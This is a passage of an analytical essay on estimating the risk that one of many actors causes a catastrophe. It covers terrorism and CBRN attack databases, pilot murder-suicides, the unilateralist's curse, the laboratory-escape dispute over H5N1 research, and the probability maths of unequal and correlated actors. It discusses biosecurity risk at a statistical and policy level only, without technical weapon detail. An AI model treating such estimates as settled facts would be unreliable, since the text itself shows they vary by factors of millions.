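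The two results are compatible if Cooper's 10^−7 is the annual chance that a person carries out an attack, and almost no attack kills everyone. Ten billion people would then carry out 1,000 attacks a year, or 8 million in 8,000 years. An average of 8,000 years to extinction implies that each attack has about a one in 8 million chance of killing everyone. Sotos's P, by contrast, is the chance that a person ends civilization. Using one model's value of P in the other could therefore introduce an error of a factor of 8 million.

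Six hours is an absurd result, but it shows how small P would have to be if everyone had the ability. For a population of ten billion to have a median survival time of 700 years, P would have to be 10^−13, or one in ten trillion, per year.

### The doomsday button

Even a very small group is dangerous if P is high. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016), a philosopher who writes about human extinction, imagines a world of 10 billion people in which 500 have a "doomsday button" that would cause total destruction. If each of the 500 has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by accident, Torres puts the chance of collapse at 99 percent per decade. The formula gives 99.3 percent (1 − 0.99^500), with a median survival time of about 17 months.

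Nearly all of this danger comes from the 1 percent chance per decade, which is about one in a thousand per year, or ten thousand times Sotos's 10^−7. If P were 10^−7, the median survival time with the same 500 people would be about 14,000 years. A 1 percent chance per decade is easier to believe for accidents, which Torres had in mind, than for deliberate destruction.

Torres also compares two worlds to show that counting weapons is not enough. In one, nearly everyone has access to many kinds of world-destroying weapons, but the people are peaceful. In the other, only a quarter of the population has access to a single such weapon, but the people are psychopaths. The second world is more dangerous despite having fewer weapons and fewer people with access to them.

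According to Torres, most real terrorists would not want to end humanity. The Irish Republican Army wanted a united Ireland and the Islamic State wanted to rule the Middle East, and both goals require survivors. The people Torres worries about include apocalyptic sects, ecoterrorists who think humans must disappear to save nature, and people who want to kill as many others as possible before dying themselves. Torres also includes negative utilitarians, who believe morality is about minimizing suffering, because some versions of that view seem to favor a world with nobody left to suffer.

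Some people who would want to destroy the world may become dangerous only when a suitable weapon exists. Estimates based on the historical record of terrorism can therefore be too high or too low. The record includes many terrorists who would never want to destroy the world, and it leaves out people who would but have never had a reason to attack with lesser weapons.

### How often anyone tries

The main public record of attempts to use unconventional weapons is the *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks by groups and individuals outside government. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2021) introduced the database with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. The database includes failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots" as well as attacks, but only those with an ideological motive, according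 to its page at START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland.

The successor to this database covers 1990 to 2024. In *Foundational Datasets* (2025), Binder counts 593 events, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. These killed at least 546 people, or about two per attack or attempt.

World population averaged about 6.8 billion over those 35 years, so there was roughly one attack a year for every 840 million people. That rate, 1.2 × 10^−9 per person per year, is about 12,000 times higher than the 10^−13 that would keep a world of ten billion capable people safe for 700 years.

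But this rate is not an estimate of P. Its denominator is all of humanity, while P applies only to capable people. It also counts mostly small attacks, and few of the attackers could have expected to end civilization. More than 80 percent of the attacks used chemicals, and only 28 attacks used a biological agent. Since 2011, every biological attack has used a toxin, which can poison people but cannot spread from one person to another.

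The rate of attacks can change a lot. According to Binder, the number of events has generally fallen since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten. Most of the peaks came from a few organizations: Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 43 percent of attacks took place during an active insurgency. P therefore varies with circumstances, and a value from one decade may not fit the next. The decline is also some evidence that wider access to knowledge does not automatically lead to more attacks, but it is weak evidence about biotechnology because most of the attackers used simple chemicals.

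The count is certainly too low. It excludes people who attack for money, revenge or spite, so Binder's team started a separate database of crimes. The first 71 cases, mostly from 2014 to 2023, caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Police may also keep foiled plots secret. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year had such intentions.

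For his own estimate, Righetti needed to know how many of every million people with the ability would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus to cause an epidemic. He compared several methods of estimating this narrower rate.

| Method | Attempts per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Past attempts to obtain biological weapons | about 0.01 |
| Comparison with plots to assassinate US presidents | about 0.1 |
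| Number of people with certain extreme beliefs, times the share who act violently on such beliefs | at least 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Survey of experts and forecasters, for science graduates | at most 0.01 to 100 |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of five million. Even the methods that use real events depend on very few of them. The first row is based on about two science graduates in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one. With only two events, the expected number could easily have been anywhere from about 0.2 to 7, and that range doesn't account for doubt about whether the two cases belong in the count.

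The second row's denominator is too small if the rate is meant to cover all Americans. Righetti divides 32 known assassination plots since the Second World War by 400 million person-years (the number of people multiplied by the years each was at risk), but the US population has lived through about 18 billion person-years since 1945. Using that figure would give a rate of about 0.002 per million person-years, more than forty times lower. The smaller denominator makes sense only if the comparison is with a limited group, such as people with a scientific education.

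Righetti estimated 0.3 attempts per million for PhD biologists, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for others. His ranges for the first two extend about ten times higher and lower. Multiplying these rates by the numbers of capable people gives about a 0.8 percent chance of an attack each year. He estimated that about one attack in five would cause an epidemic that killed at least 10,000 people. His final estimate is a 0.15 percent yearly chance of such an epidemic, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimate was 0.1 percent. Their agreement is reassuring, but they filled in the same model, so they could have shared its mistakes.

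Dividing 0.15 percent by 89,000 capable people gives a yearly chance of 1.7 × 10^−8 per person, which is between the two values of P in Sotos's examples. But an epidemic that kills 10,000 people is far smaller than a catastrophe that ends civilization, so P in Sotos's model should be well below Righetti's figure.

Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million would want to destroy civilization. That is a share of the population, while P is a chance per year, so the two can't be compared directly. If each of these people made one attempt in 50 years of adult life, a share of one in a million would give 0.02 attempts per million people per year, which is close to Righetti's rate for science graduates. If they tried every year, the rate would be fifty times higher.

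### Pilots who crash on purpose

Airline pilots can kill a hundred or more people on any working day, so their record is some evidence of how often capable people commit mass murder. In *Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft* (2016), Kenedi and colleagues searched medical and aviation records up to April 2015. They found 13 murder-suicides by pilots, six of them by pilots of passenger airliners.

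Intersec's *Pilot Mass-Murder Suicides*, an article in a security trade magazine, cites an industry estimate of 601 million airline flights between 2004 and June 2022. The six cases cover a period that only partly overlaps this one, but six cases in 601 million flights would be about one per 100 million. If each flight has two pilots and each pilot makes 300 flights a year, the rate is about 1.5 per million pilots per year, fifteen times Sotos's 10^−7.

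There are reasons to think the rate would be higher for an ordinary group with the same power. Airlines and regulators screen pilots for mental illness and monitor them for drug abuse. Investigators also hesitate to call a crash a suicide without clear proof. Kenedi and colleagues estimate that if American crashes follow the British pattern, investigators identify fewer than a third of the suicides.

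But most of these pilots probably did not want to destroy the world. Kenedi and colleagues found factors such as money troubles, legal trouble, conflict at work and failing relationships. They also found 65 pilots who killed only themselves, about five out of six of the suicidal pilots in their records. A suicidal biologist does not need to start an epidemic to die, whereas an airline pilot who chooses to die by crashing a normal flight will also kill the passengers. The pilots' rate is therefore not a direct estimate of P.

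The pilot cases are better evidence that P depends on working conditions. Five of the six airline pilots acted after they were left alone in the cockpit. In the sixth case, on a Japan Air flight in 1982, two other crew members wrestled the controls away from the pilot, and 147 people survived. A rule that nobody works alone with the means of mass killing could lower P without changing anyone's character or reducing E.

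### When skill and intent are linked

Kenedi and colleagues left out the attacks of September 11, 2001, because organized terrorism has different causes from suicide. This was reasonable for their purpose, but the attacks show how a rate based on an existing profession can fail. The men who flew the four hijacked planes were terrorists who took flying lessons, so multiplying the number of airline pilots by their usual rate of murder-suicide would not have predicted the attacks. Nearly 3,000 people died in them, compared with 732 in all 18 murder-suicides by pilots and passengers in the study.

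The share of people who are both capable and willing equals the product of the two shares only if skill and intent are independent. The general formula is

**Share who are both = (share capable × share willing) + covariance**

The covariance is positive if capable people are more likely than others to be willing, and negative if they are less likely. It would usually be a modest correction when both traits are common, but when both are very rare it can be far larger than the product of their frequencies.

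Suppose that 89,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people are capable and 8,200 are willing. If the traits are independent, the expected number of people with both is 0.09. The actual number could be anything from zero to 8,200. A correlation of just 0.0004 between the two traits, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, would raise the expected number more than a hundredfold, from 0.09 to 10. No ordinary survey could detect a correlation this weak.

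There are good reasons to expect a negative correlation between ability and intent. Scientific training takes years, and it usually gives people a career and colleagues who might notice if something were wrong. Attackers also tend to be impatient. Righetti estimates from case studies and surveys that, of those who spend at least a month on a plot, about 32 percent would continue for three months, 8 percent for a year and 4 percent for two years. Binder finds that most people who have pursued unconventional weapons lacked significant chemical or biological skills.

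Other evidence suggests that ability and willingness are positively correlated. Several of the experts Righetti interviewed pointed out that biologists are more aware that such an attack is possible. They are also more likely to succeed, which makes an attempt more attractive to them. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher, was responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001. Binder reports that sophisticated attempts with biological agents are extremely rare, and that those on record were crimes involving insiders.

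Righetti allows for this by giving PhD biologists ten times the intent of science graduates. PhD biologists are a fifth of the people he counts as capable but account for about three quarters of the expected attacks. If they had the same intent as other science graduates, the yearly chance of an attack would fall from about 0.8 percent to about 0.24 percent.

Giving each profession its own rate still misses people who learn a skill in order to attack. It is better to count them by starting with the number of willing people and estimating what share would gain the ability. If 1 percent of the 8,200 willing people did so, 82 people would be both capable and willing, about 900 times the 0.09 expected if skill and willingness were independent. A group can also combine the two traits even if no one in it has both at the start, as when a leader with the intent recruits scientists who have the skill.

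The share of plotters who would gain the ability depends on how long the weapon takes to make. If Righetti's figures for persistence are right, cutting that time from a year to three months would quadruple the share who last long enough, from 8 percent to 32. Easier technology therefore raises the number of capable people most among those already trying. It may also attract people who would otherwise have used a gun or a bomb. Binder knows of 32 abandoned plots to use unconventional weapons. In at least 12 of them, the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. Some might not have switched if the unconventional weapon had been easier to make.

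AI could change E and P together in this way. Righetti considers a system that enables another 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus and also helps attackers with planning. Without new safeguards, the number of capable people rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15 percent to 1.05 percent. The increase in risk is smaller because most of the newcomers are not biologists, and Righetti assumes that they are much less likely to intend an attack, even after he doubles their rate of intent because the task is easier.

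Amodei's worry about disturbed and unskilled attackers implies the opposite. An elevenfold increase in capable people would raise the risk more than elevenfold, because the newcomers would have a higher P than today's experts. The evidence on attackers' education can't settle this. Binder's database of 541 individual attackers and plotters includes 54 with some postgraduate education, which is 36 percent of those whose education is known but only 10 percent of the total. Of the 12 attackers who each killed five or more people, only one was known to have an advanced education. That fits Amodei's view of who tends to kill, but those attacks needed little skill, so they don't show how many people would have done something worse if they had known how.

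## Adding accidents and errors of judgment

People who mean no harm can also cause a catastrophe, and there are far more of them than would-be attackers. Some act deliberately because they wrongly expect a good result, and others have an accident. Both risks add up across actors as the risk of attack does, so an estimate that includes only malice is too low.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten laboratories each discover how to make a dangerous virus more contagious and must decide whether to publish. Publishing would do more harm than good. All ten want what is best for the world, but each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that publication is worthwhile. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. With 50 laboratories, it is about 92 percent.

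Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem and gave a simple model of it. Each of N actors estimates the value of an action as V + d, where V is the true value and d is a random error. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. When V is negative, that takes an error larger than −V. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, each actor's chance of going ahead is p = 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one does is

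**P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V)^N**

The group acts too often even when each actor's errors average zero, because the most optimistic estimate decides whether anyone acts, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single actor goes ahead 16 percent of the time, and there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one of four will. If the true value is −3, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is only 6.5 percent, even with 50 actors. The curse is therefore weaker when the harm is more obvious.

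These percentages apply only when the opportunity exists and the action is in fact harmful. A full estimate also needs the number of such opportunities and the chance that a harmful action leads to catastrophe.

Bostrom and colleagues give several real cases. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one, the landowner Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had kept it secret. Then the staff of the *Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism and published it. Similarly, if several companies can each publish the parameters of a powerful AI model, it takes only one of them to make the model public.

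The opposite problem arises when every member of a group can block an action, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can. The most pessimistic member then decides the outcome, and too many good proposals fail.

### Remedies and their costs

Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position should act alone less often, so that their restraint cancels the group's bias. One way is to share data and reasoning before deciding. But sharing takes time and may itself release the dangerous information. The actors may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree after sharing.

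Actors who cannot talk to each other can each require a higher estimate of an action's value before going ahead. Each actor assumes its own estimate is the highest in the group and works out what the action would be worth in that case. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero, but two actors should each require an estimate of 0.54, and four should each require 1. Each actor needs to know roughly how many others there are, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could do the calculation.

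A higher bar need not prevent many good actions. To cut the risk for the 50 laboratories from 92 percent to 5 percent, each would have to publish only if its estimate was above about 1.4. If the true value of publication were +0.5 instead, at least one laboratory would still almost certainly publish.

The actors can also give the decision to one member or to the group. If five actors each err 5 percent of the time, the chance of a harmful action is 23 percent when anyone can act alone, 5 percent when one chosen member decides, and 0.1 percent when a majority decides. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following year. But under national rules, actors in the most permissive country can still go ahead, and a vote among those able to act excludes everyone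 else who would suffer the consequences.

Any of these remedies could also stop people who are right when most of their peers are wrong. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have opposed it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that a vote that included outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, when pressure to conform was stronger. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends acting alone more generally. Its case is strongest for mistakes that people can correct and much weaker for an engineered virus, which nobody can recall after it has spread.

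### The dispute over laboratory escapes

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his lab had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread among mammals. According to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*, he called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make." He thought the research would help scientists prepare for pandemics, but his critics feared that a lab worker could unknowingly catch the virus and carry it home.

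Lynn Klotz, a biochemist at an arms control organization, and Edward Sylvester, a journalism professor, published an early estimate in 2012. Their HuffPost summary, *Managing Risks That Endanger Health*, gives an 80 percent chance of at least one escape in 12.8 years from 42 laboratories working on potential pandemic viruses. That implies about a 0.3 percent chance per laboratory per year. They left open whether an escape would cause a pandemic, and Klotz has since called these results out of date.

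In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) used American records from 2004 to 2010, which showed four undetected or unreported infections over 2,044 laboratory-years in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. The rate was about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year, somewhat lower than in the 2012 estimate. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18 percent chance of at least one escape. They put the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic at 1 to 30 percent.

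Their worst case used a rate of 2.4 percent a year, from a government assessment of a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas. That assessment put the chance of a foot-and-mouth outbreak from the site at 70 percent over 50 years. The government later cut that 50-year estimate to 0.11 percent, which a National Research Council committee criticized as too optimistic about human error. The 2.4 percent rate is still a poor guide to influenza research, because foot-and-mouth is a livestock disease and can escape by routes other than an infected worker.

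The infectious disease experts Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, also started from 0.2 percent. They multiplied it by a 5 to 60 percent chance of global spread and got a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. They estimated that such a pandemic would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people, although multiplying their inputs gives about 17 million to 1.6 billion.

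They also tried records from laboratories at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which showed about one infection per 100 full-time workers per year. A laboratory with ten such workers would have nearly a 10 percent chance of an infection each year, almost fifty times the other rate, so the choice of records can matter more than the choice of formula.

### How the same records led to 33 billion years

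In January 2015, Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that the critics had ignored the precautions in laboratories like his. He started from the same American records and lowered the estimate of the risk step by step.

| Fouchier's change | Risk divided by |
|---|---|
| Counts fewer than one infection, because none of the four involved a virus | 4 |
| Uses the rate per person, for a laboratory of ten people | 3.4 |
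| Allows for airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Allows for vaccination of workers | 2.9 |
| Allows for antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 |
| Assumes that vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 |
| Assumes that quarantine limits their contacts | 100 |
| Assumes that a virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 |

Together these changes divide the risk by about 40 million. The first five reduce the chance of an infection by a factor of about 2,000, to less than one infection per million years. The other three reduce the chance of spread by a factor of 20,000. Fouchier concluded that an infection from his laboratory would spread to someone else far less than once in 33 billion years.

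Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed nearly every step. If nobody saw a viral infection in 2,044 laboratory-years, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by 2,044, or about 0.15 percent, which is hardly lower than the 0.2 percent they had used. They called the factors of 10 for safer practices and 100 for quarantine arbitrary because no data supported them. For treated workers, they thought a 5- to 8-fold reduction was more realistic than a 100-fold one, and only if someone noticed the infection and the drugs worked. The factor for vaccination partly double-counted protection, because many workers in the original records were already vaccinated.

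Most seriously, one mistake can defeat several precautions at once. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff sent out material they wrongly believed was harmless or free of a dangerous virus. Quarantine, drugs and vaccinated staff at the original laboratory do little to protect people elsewhere who do not know they are at risk. If 5 percent of infections go unnoticed and each of these has a 5 percent chance of spreading, the overall chance of spread is at least 0.25 percent, however well the precautions work in the other 95 percent of cases. That is a thousand times Fouchier's lowest figure.

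Fouchier's argument about ferrets also weakens his case for the research. If viruses adapted to ferrets are usually less dangerous to people, they are less useful for predicting which natural viruses might cause a pandemic.

In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, Klotz (2015) applied Fouchier's infection rate to 30 laboratories over ten years and found a 0.03 percent chance of at least one infection. If an infection had a 10 percent chance of starting a pandemic, and a pandemic would kill 140 million people, the expected toll was 4,200 deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year, which Klotz considered unacceptable.

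In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier (2015) answered that little more than a handful of laboratories did such work and that the chance of spread was about 1 in 100,000, not 1 in 10. Counting six laboratories instead of 30 would divide Klotz's result by five, but using Fouchier's chance of spread would divide it by 10,000. Fouchier conceded that his factor of 10 for safer practices needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that safety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus.

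### Later estimates

The US government stopped funding some of this research in 2014 and commissioned a risk assessment from the company Gryphon Scientific. According to Undark, the company's 2016 report estimated that US influenza and coronavirus laboratories would cause one accidental infection every 3 to 8.5 years, each with about a 1 in 250 chance of leading to a pandemic. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.05 to 0.13 percent chance per year that an accident at one of these laboratories leads to a pandemic.

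*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a wider range from the same report, 0.002 to 0.1 percent. It multiplies that range by two to include deliberate misuse and by four to include research in other countries, which gives a worldwide chance of 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year. The range for accidents alone would be half as high.

Klotz later narrowed his count to laboratories that make bird flu transmissible among mammals. He searched for published experiments of this kind for *Minimum Estimate of Number of Labs Influenza PPP Research Enterprise* (2019) and found 17 papers. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, report that he found a 15.8 percent chance of an escape and about a 2.5 percent chance of a pandemic for 14 laboratories over five years. They give his yearly rate of escape per laboratory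 as 0.3 percent, but that would produce a 19 percent chance of an escape, so the rate he used was probably closer to 0.25 percent.

| Estimate | Chance of infection or escape per laboratory-year | Laboratories and period | Chance that one causes a pandemic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klotz and Sylvester, 2012 | about 0.3% | 42 for 12.8 years | not given | 80% chance of escape |
| Klotz and Sylvester, 2014 | 0.2% | 10 for 10 years | 1–30% | 18% chance of escape |
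| The same, worst case | 2.4% | 10 for 10 years | 30% | 91% chance of escape, 27% of a pandemic |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014 | 0.2% | 1 for 1 year | 5–60% | 0.01–0.1% chance of a pandemic |
| Fouchier, January 2015 | under 0.0001% | 1 for 1 year | under 0.00025–0.003% (any spread) | under 1 in 33 billion chance of spread |
| Klotz, 2015, with Fouchier's infection rate | 0.0001% | 30 for 10 years | 10% | 0.003% chance of a pandemic |
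| Gryphon, 2016 | not given separately | all relevant US laboratories for 1 year | 0.4% | 0.05–0.13% chance of a pandemic |
| Klotz, later estimate | about 0.25% | 14 for 5 years | about 16% | 2.5% chance of a pandemic |

Estimates of the chance that an infection causes a pandemic run from 0.4 to 60 percent, except for Fouchier's, which is at least a hundred times lower than any of the others. Rocco Casagrande, a co-founder of Gryphon, told Undark that the report itself explains why estimating the absolute risk is a bad idea. He had more confidence in comparisons between types of research, but Klotz thought the data were good enough for a specific estimate.

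### What accident records show

Laboratory accidents are common, but few lead to a known infection. From 2004 to 2010, American laboratories sent 639 reports of possible releases to the CDC, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven of these involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person.

Those 11 cases are weak evidence about the chance of spread. If each infection had a 5 percent chance of spreading, there would be a 57 percent chance that none of the 11 did. Even a 20 percent chance of spread would be consistent with the record. To show directly that the chance is below 1 in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 infections with no spread. None of the 11 infections involved a virus, so they are also a poor guide to pandemic influenza.

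Other records show that viruses do infect laboratory workers. A 2026 review, *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, cites 309 infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021 and traces 69.3 percent of them to procedural errors. It also lists six escapes of the SARS virus from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China, four of them from the same Chinese laboratory. Klotz and Sylvester include later SARS outbreaks among the laboratory escapes that spread beyond staff.

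No confirmed laboratory escape has caused a pandemic, but two possible cases remain in dispute. Klotz and Sylvester attribute the 1977 influenza pandemic to a laboratory, while Fouchier says nobody knows what happened. Some scientists suspect that Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident. Counting either case would sharply raise the estimated chance that an escape becomes a pandemic, because so few escapes of contagious viruses are known.

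Canada requires laboratories to report incidents, which should make its records more complete. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine infections in six years, six of them with the common bacteria *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 exposures that year, or 3.8 per 100 licenses, and two suspected infections, or about 0.2 per 100 licenses. The infection rate is close to the American rate of 0.2 percent per laboratory, but this is partly a coincidence, because a license is not the same as a laboratory and the Canadian figures cover much less dangerous work.

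### Separating the accident from its spread

Accident records can support a rough estimate of how often workers become infected, at least for ordinary laboratories. The chance that an infection becomes a pandemic depends mostly on models and judgment. An estimate should therefore state the two numbers separately. If a is the yearly chance of an infection in each laboratory and s is the chance that the infection becomes a pandemic, then for n laboratories over y years

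**P(at least one pandemic) = 1 − (1 − as)^(ny)**

Multiplying a and s before adding up the years accounts for every escape, each of which could start a pandemic. In their worst case, Klotz and Sylvester instead multiplied the 91 percent chance of at least one escape by a 30 percent chance of a pandemic and got 27 percent. This is too low because ten laboratories, each with a 2.4 percent chance of an escape per year, would average 2.4 escapes in ten years. The formula gives 51 percent. The two methods agree closely when escapes are rare.

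Estimating the chance of a first infection separately from the chance that it spreads also helps show what a precaution can achieve. Cohen and colleagues simulated the spread of a virus like the original Covid-19 strain after it infected one laboratory worker. Without routine testing, the chance of an outbreak of at least 50 people was 42 percent. Weekly tests reduced it to between 20 and 30 percent, depending on how accurate the tests were and how quickly infected people isolated. Five tests a week reduced it to between 12 and 19 percent. Testing can't prevent the first infection, so it helps only by reducing the chance of spread. An outbreak of 50 people is also far from a pandemic, so using these percentages to estimate the chance of a pandemic requires a further estimate of how often such an outbreak escapes control.

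A clear estimate for ten laboratories over ten years might state a 0.2 percent yearly chance of infection per laboratory, based on four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, and a 5 to 60 percent chance that an infection spreads globally, based on models. The chance of a pandemic is then 1 to 11 percent. Someone who accepts the infection rate but prefers Fouchier's chance of spread can replace that one number, which lowers the result to at most about 6 in a million.

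## Correcting for actors who differ, learn or share a flaw

The estimate for ten laboratories gives each the same chance of an infection and treats them as independent. Real actors differ, and a single fault or event can affect many of them at once. Correcting for this can raise or lower a result, either very little or by a factor of thousands.

Suppose 1,000 actors have an average chance of one in a thousand of causing the catastrophe. If they are equal and independent, the chance of survival, meaning the chance that none of them causes it, is 0.999^1000, or 36.8 percent.

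### Actors with unequal chances

Suppose that half of the 1,000 actors are harmless and the other half each have a 0.002 chance of causing a catastrophe. The average chance is still 0.001. The chance of survival is 0.998^500, or 36.75 percent, compared with 36.77 percent if all 1,000 actors have the average chance. The difference is larger when fewer actors account for all the danger.

| Dangerous actors | Chance for each | Chance of survival |
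|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 36.8% |
| 500 | 0.002 | 36.8% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 36.6% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 34.9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 25.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% |

Differences between independent actors can only lower the chance of survival. The proof uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means: the nth root of the product of n non-negative numbers is never larger than their ordinary average. Here the numbers are the actors' chances of not causing a catastrophe, 1 − p₁, 1 − p₂ and so on. If p̄ is the average of the p's, then

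**[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)]^(1/n) ≤ 1 − p̄**

Raising both sides to the power n gives the chance of survival on the left and (1 − p̄)^n, the figure for equal actors, on the right. The two are equal only if all the p's are equal.

When every p is small, the differences between actors multiply the chance of survival by about e^(−nσ²/2), where σ² is the variance of the p's. With 500 harmless actors and 500 at 0.002, σ² is one in a million, so the multiplier is 0.9995. Using the average p for every actor is therefore accurate enough unless a few actors each have a chance of about 10 percent or more.

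### Uncertainty about a chance that everyone shares

Suppose that all 1,000 actors have the same chance of causing a catastrophe, but nobody knows whether it is 0 or 0.002. For example, they might all be working with the same virus, without knowing whether it can spread between people. If the two values are equally likely, the chance of survival is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.998^1000, or 56.8 percent. That is 20 percentage points higher than if the chance of causing a catastrophe were known to be 0.001 for each actor.

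Survival is more likely because all the expected catastrophes fall in the case where the chance is 0.002, and none in the case where it is 0. When the chance is 0.002, the expected number of catastrophes is two, but the second doesn't add to the probability of at least one.

The general proof uses Jensen's inequality, which concerns convex curves, meaning curves that bend upward so that a straight line between any two points on them lies above the curve. For such a curve, the average of the heights at several points is at least as great as the height at the average point. The curve (1 − p)^n is convex in p when n is more than 1, because its second derivative, n(n − 1)(1 − p)^(n−2), is never negative. Therefore

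**average of (1 − p)^n ≥ (1 − average of p)^n**

This result depends on the actors sharing the unknown value. If a separate coin toss decided whether each actor had a chance of 0 or 0.002, the chance of survival would be exactly 0.999^1000 again.

Sotos overlooks this distinction. He writes that any distribution of P around a given mean would lower the chance of survival, so his model with a uniform P describes a civilization's "best-case outcome". This is true when P differs between independent actors. But he bases the claim on the positive exponent in his survival formula, and an exponent above 1 makes survival a convex function of P. Uncertainty about a P that everyone shares therefore raises the chance of survival. With 10,000 capable people and a P of 10^−7, the median survival time is about 700 years. If P is equally likely to be 10^−8 or 1.9 × 10^−7 for everyone, its mean is the same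 but the median rises to about 1,160 years.

Uncertainty lowers the risk only compared with an estimate that uses the mean. Many people start from a best guess instead, and the mean can be much higher. Suppose the best guess for each of the 1,000 actors is 0.0001, but 0.00001 and 0.001 are equally plausible. The best guess alone gives a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe, while the mean of the three values, 0.00037, gives 30.9 percent. The correct method is to average the chances of catastrophe calculated from each value, which gives 24.6 percent.

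The number of dangers may also be unknown. *Universal Doomsday* (Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin, 2013) considers a civilization that faces several independent threats and knows so little about each that it treats every chance of surviving it, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. The average chance of surviving each threat is then 1/2, so the chance of surviving five is 1/2^5, or about 3 percent. That figure does not include an adjustment for humanity's early place in history, which is the paper's main subject. If all five threats shared the same unknown chance of survival, the figure would be 1/6, or about 17 percent.

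In another version, the chance of surviving each threat is 50 percent but the number of threats is uncertain. If there were exactly three threats, the chance of surviving them all would be 12.5 percent. Gerig and colleagues' formula gives 40 percent for one of their distributions when it averages three threats, partly because that distribution includes a 25 percent chance of no threats.

### Failures with a common cause

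A shared flaw links actors in a similar way. Many laboratories might buy the same defective filter, or many AI systems might run on the same underlying model. In the simplest version, the flaw appears with probability c and makes every actor fail. Otherwise each actor fails independently with probability q, and

**P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)^n**

Isolating the effect of the flaw requires lowering q as c rises, so that each actor's total chance, c + (1 − c)q, stays at 0.001.

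| Share of each actor's risk that comes from the flaw | At least one failure | All 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | near 0 |
| A tenth | 59.4% | 0.01% |
| Half | 39.4% | 0.05% |
| All | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Few shared causes make every actor fail. A bad year, for example, might only raise each actor's chance of failure, and the beta-binomial model covers such cases. It draws a single failure probability p for all the actors from a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on α and β. Each actor then fails independently with probability p. An actor's average chance of failure is α/(α + β), and the correlation between any two actors' failures is 1/(α + β + 1).

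If α is 1 and β is 999, the average chance is 0.001 and the correlation is about 0.001. The chance of no failures is then β/(β + n), which is 999/1,999, or about 50 percent, when n is 1,000. If α is 0.1 and β is 99.9, the average is still 0.001 but the correlation is about 0.01.

| Correlation between any two actors | At least one failure | At least ten failures |
|---|---|---|
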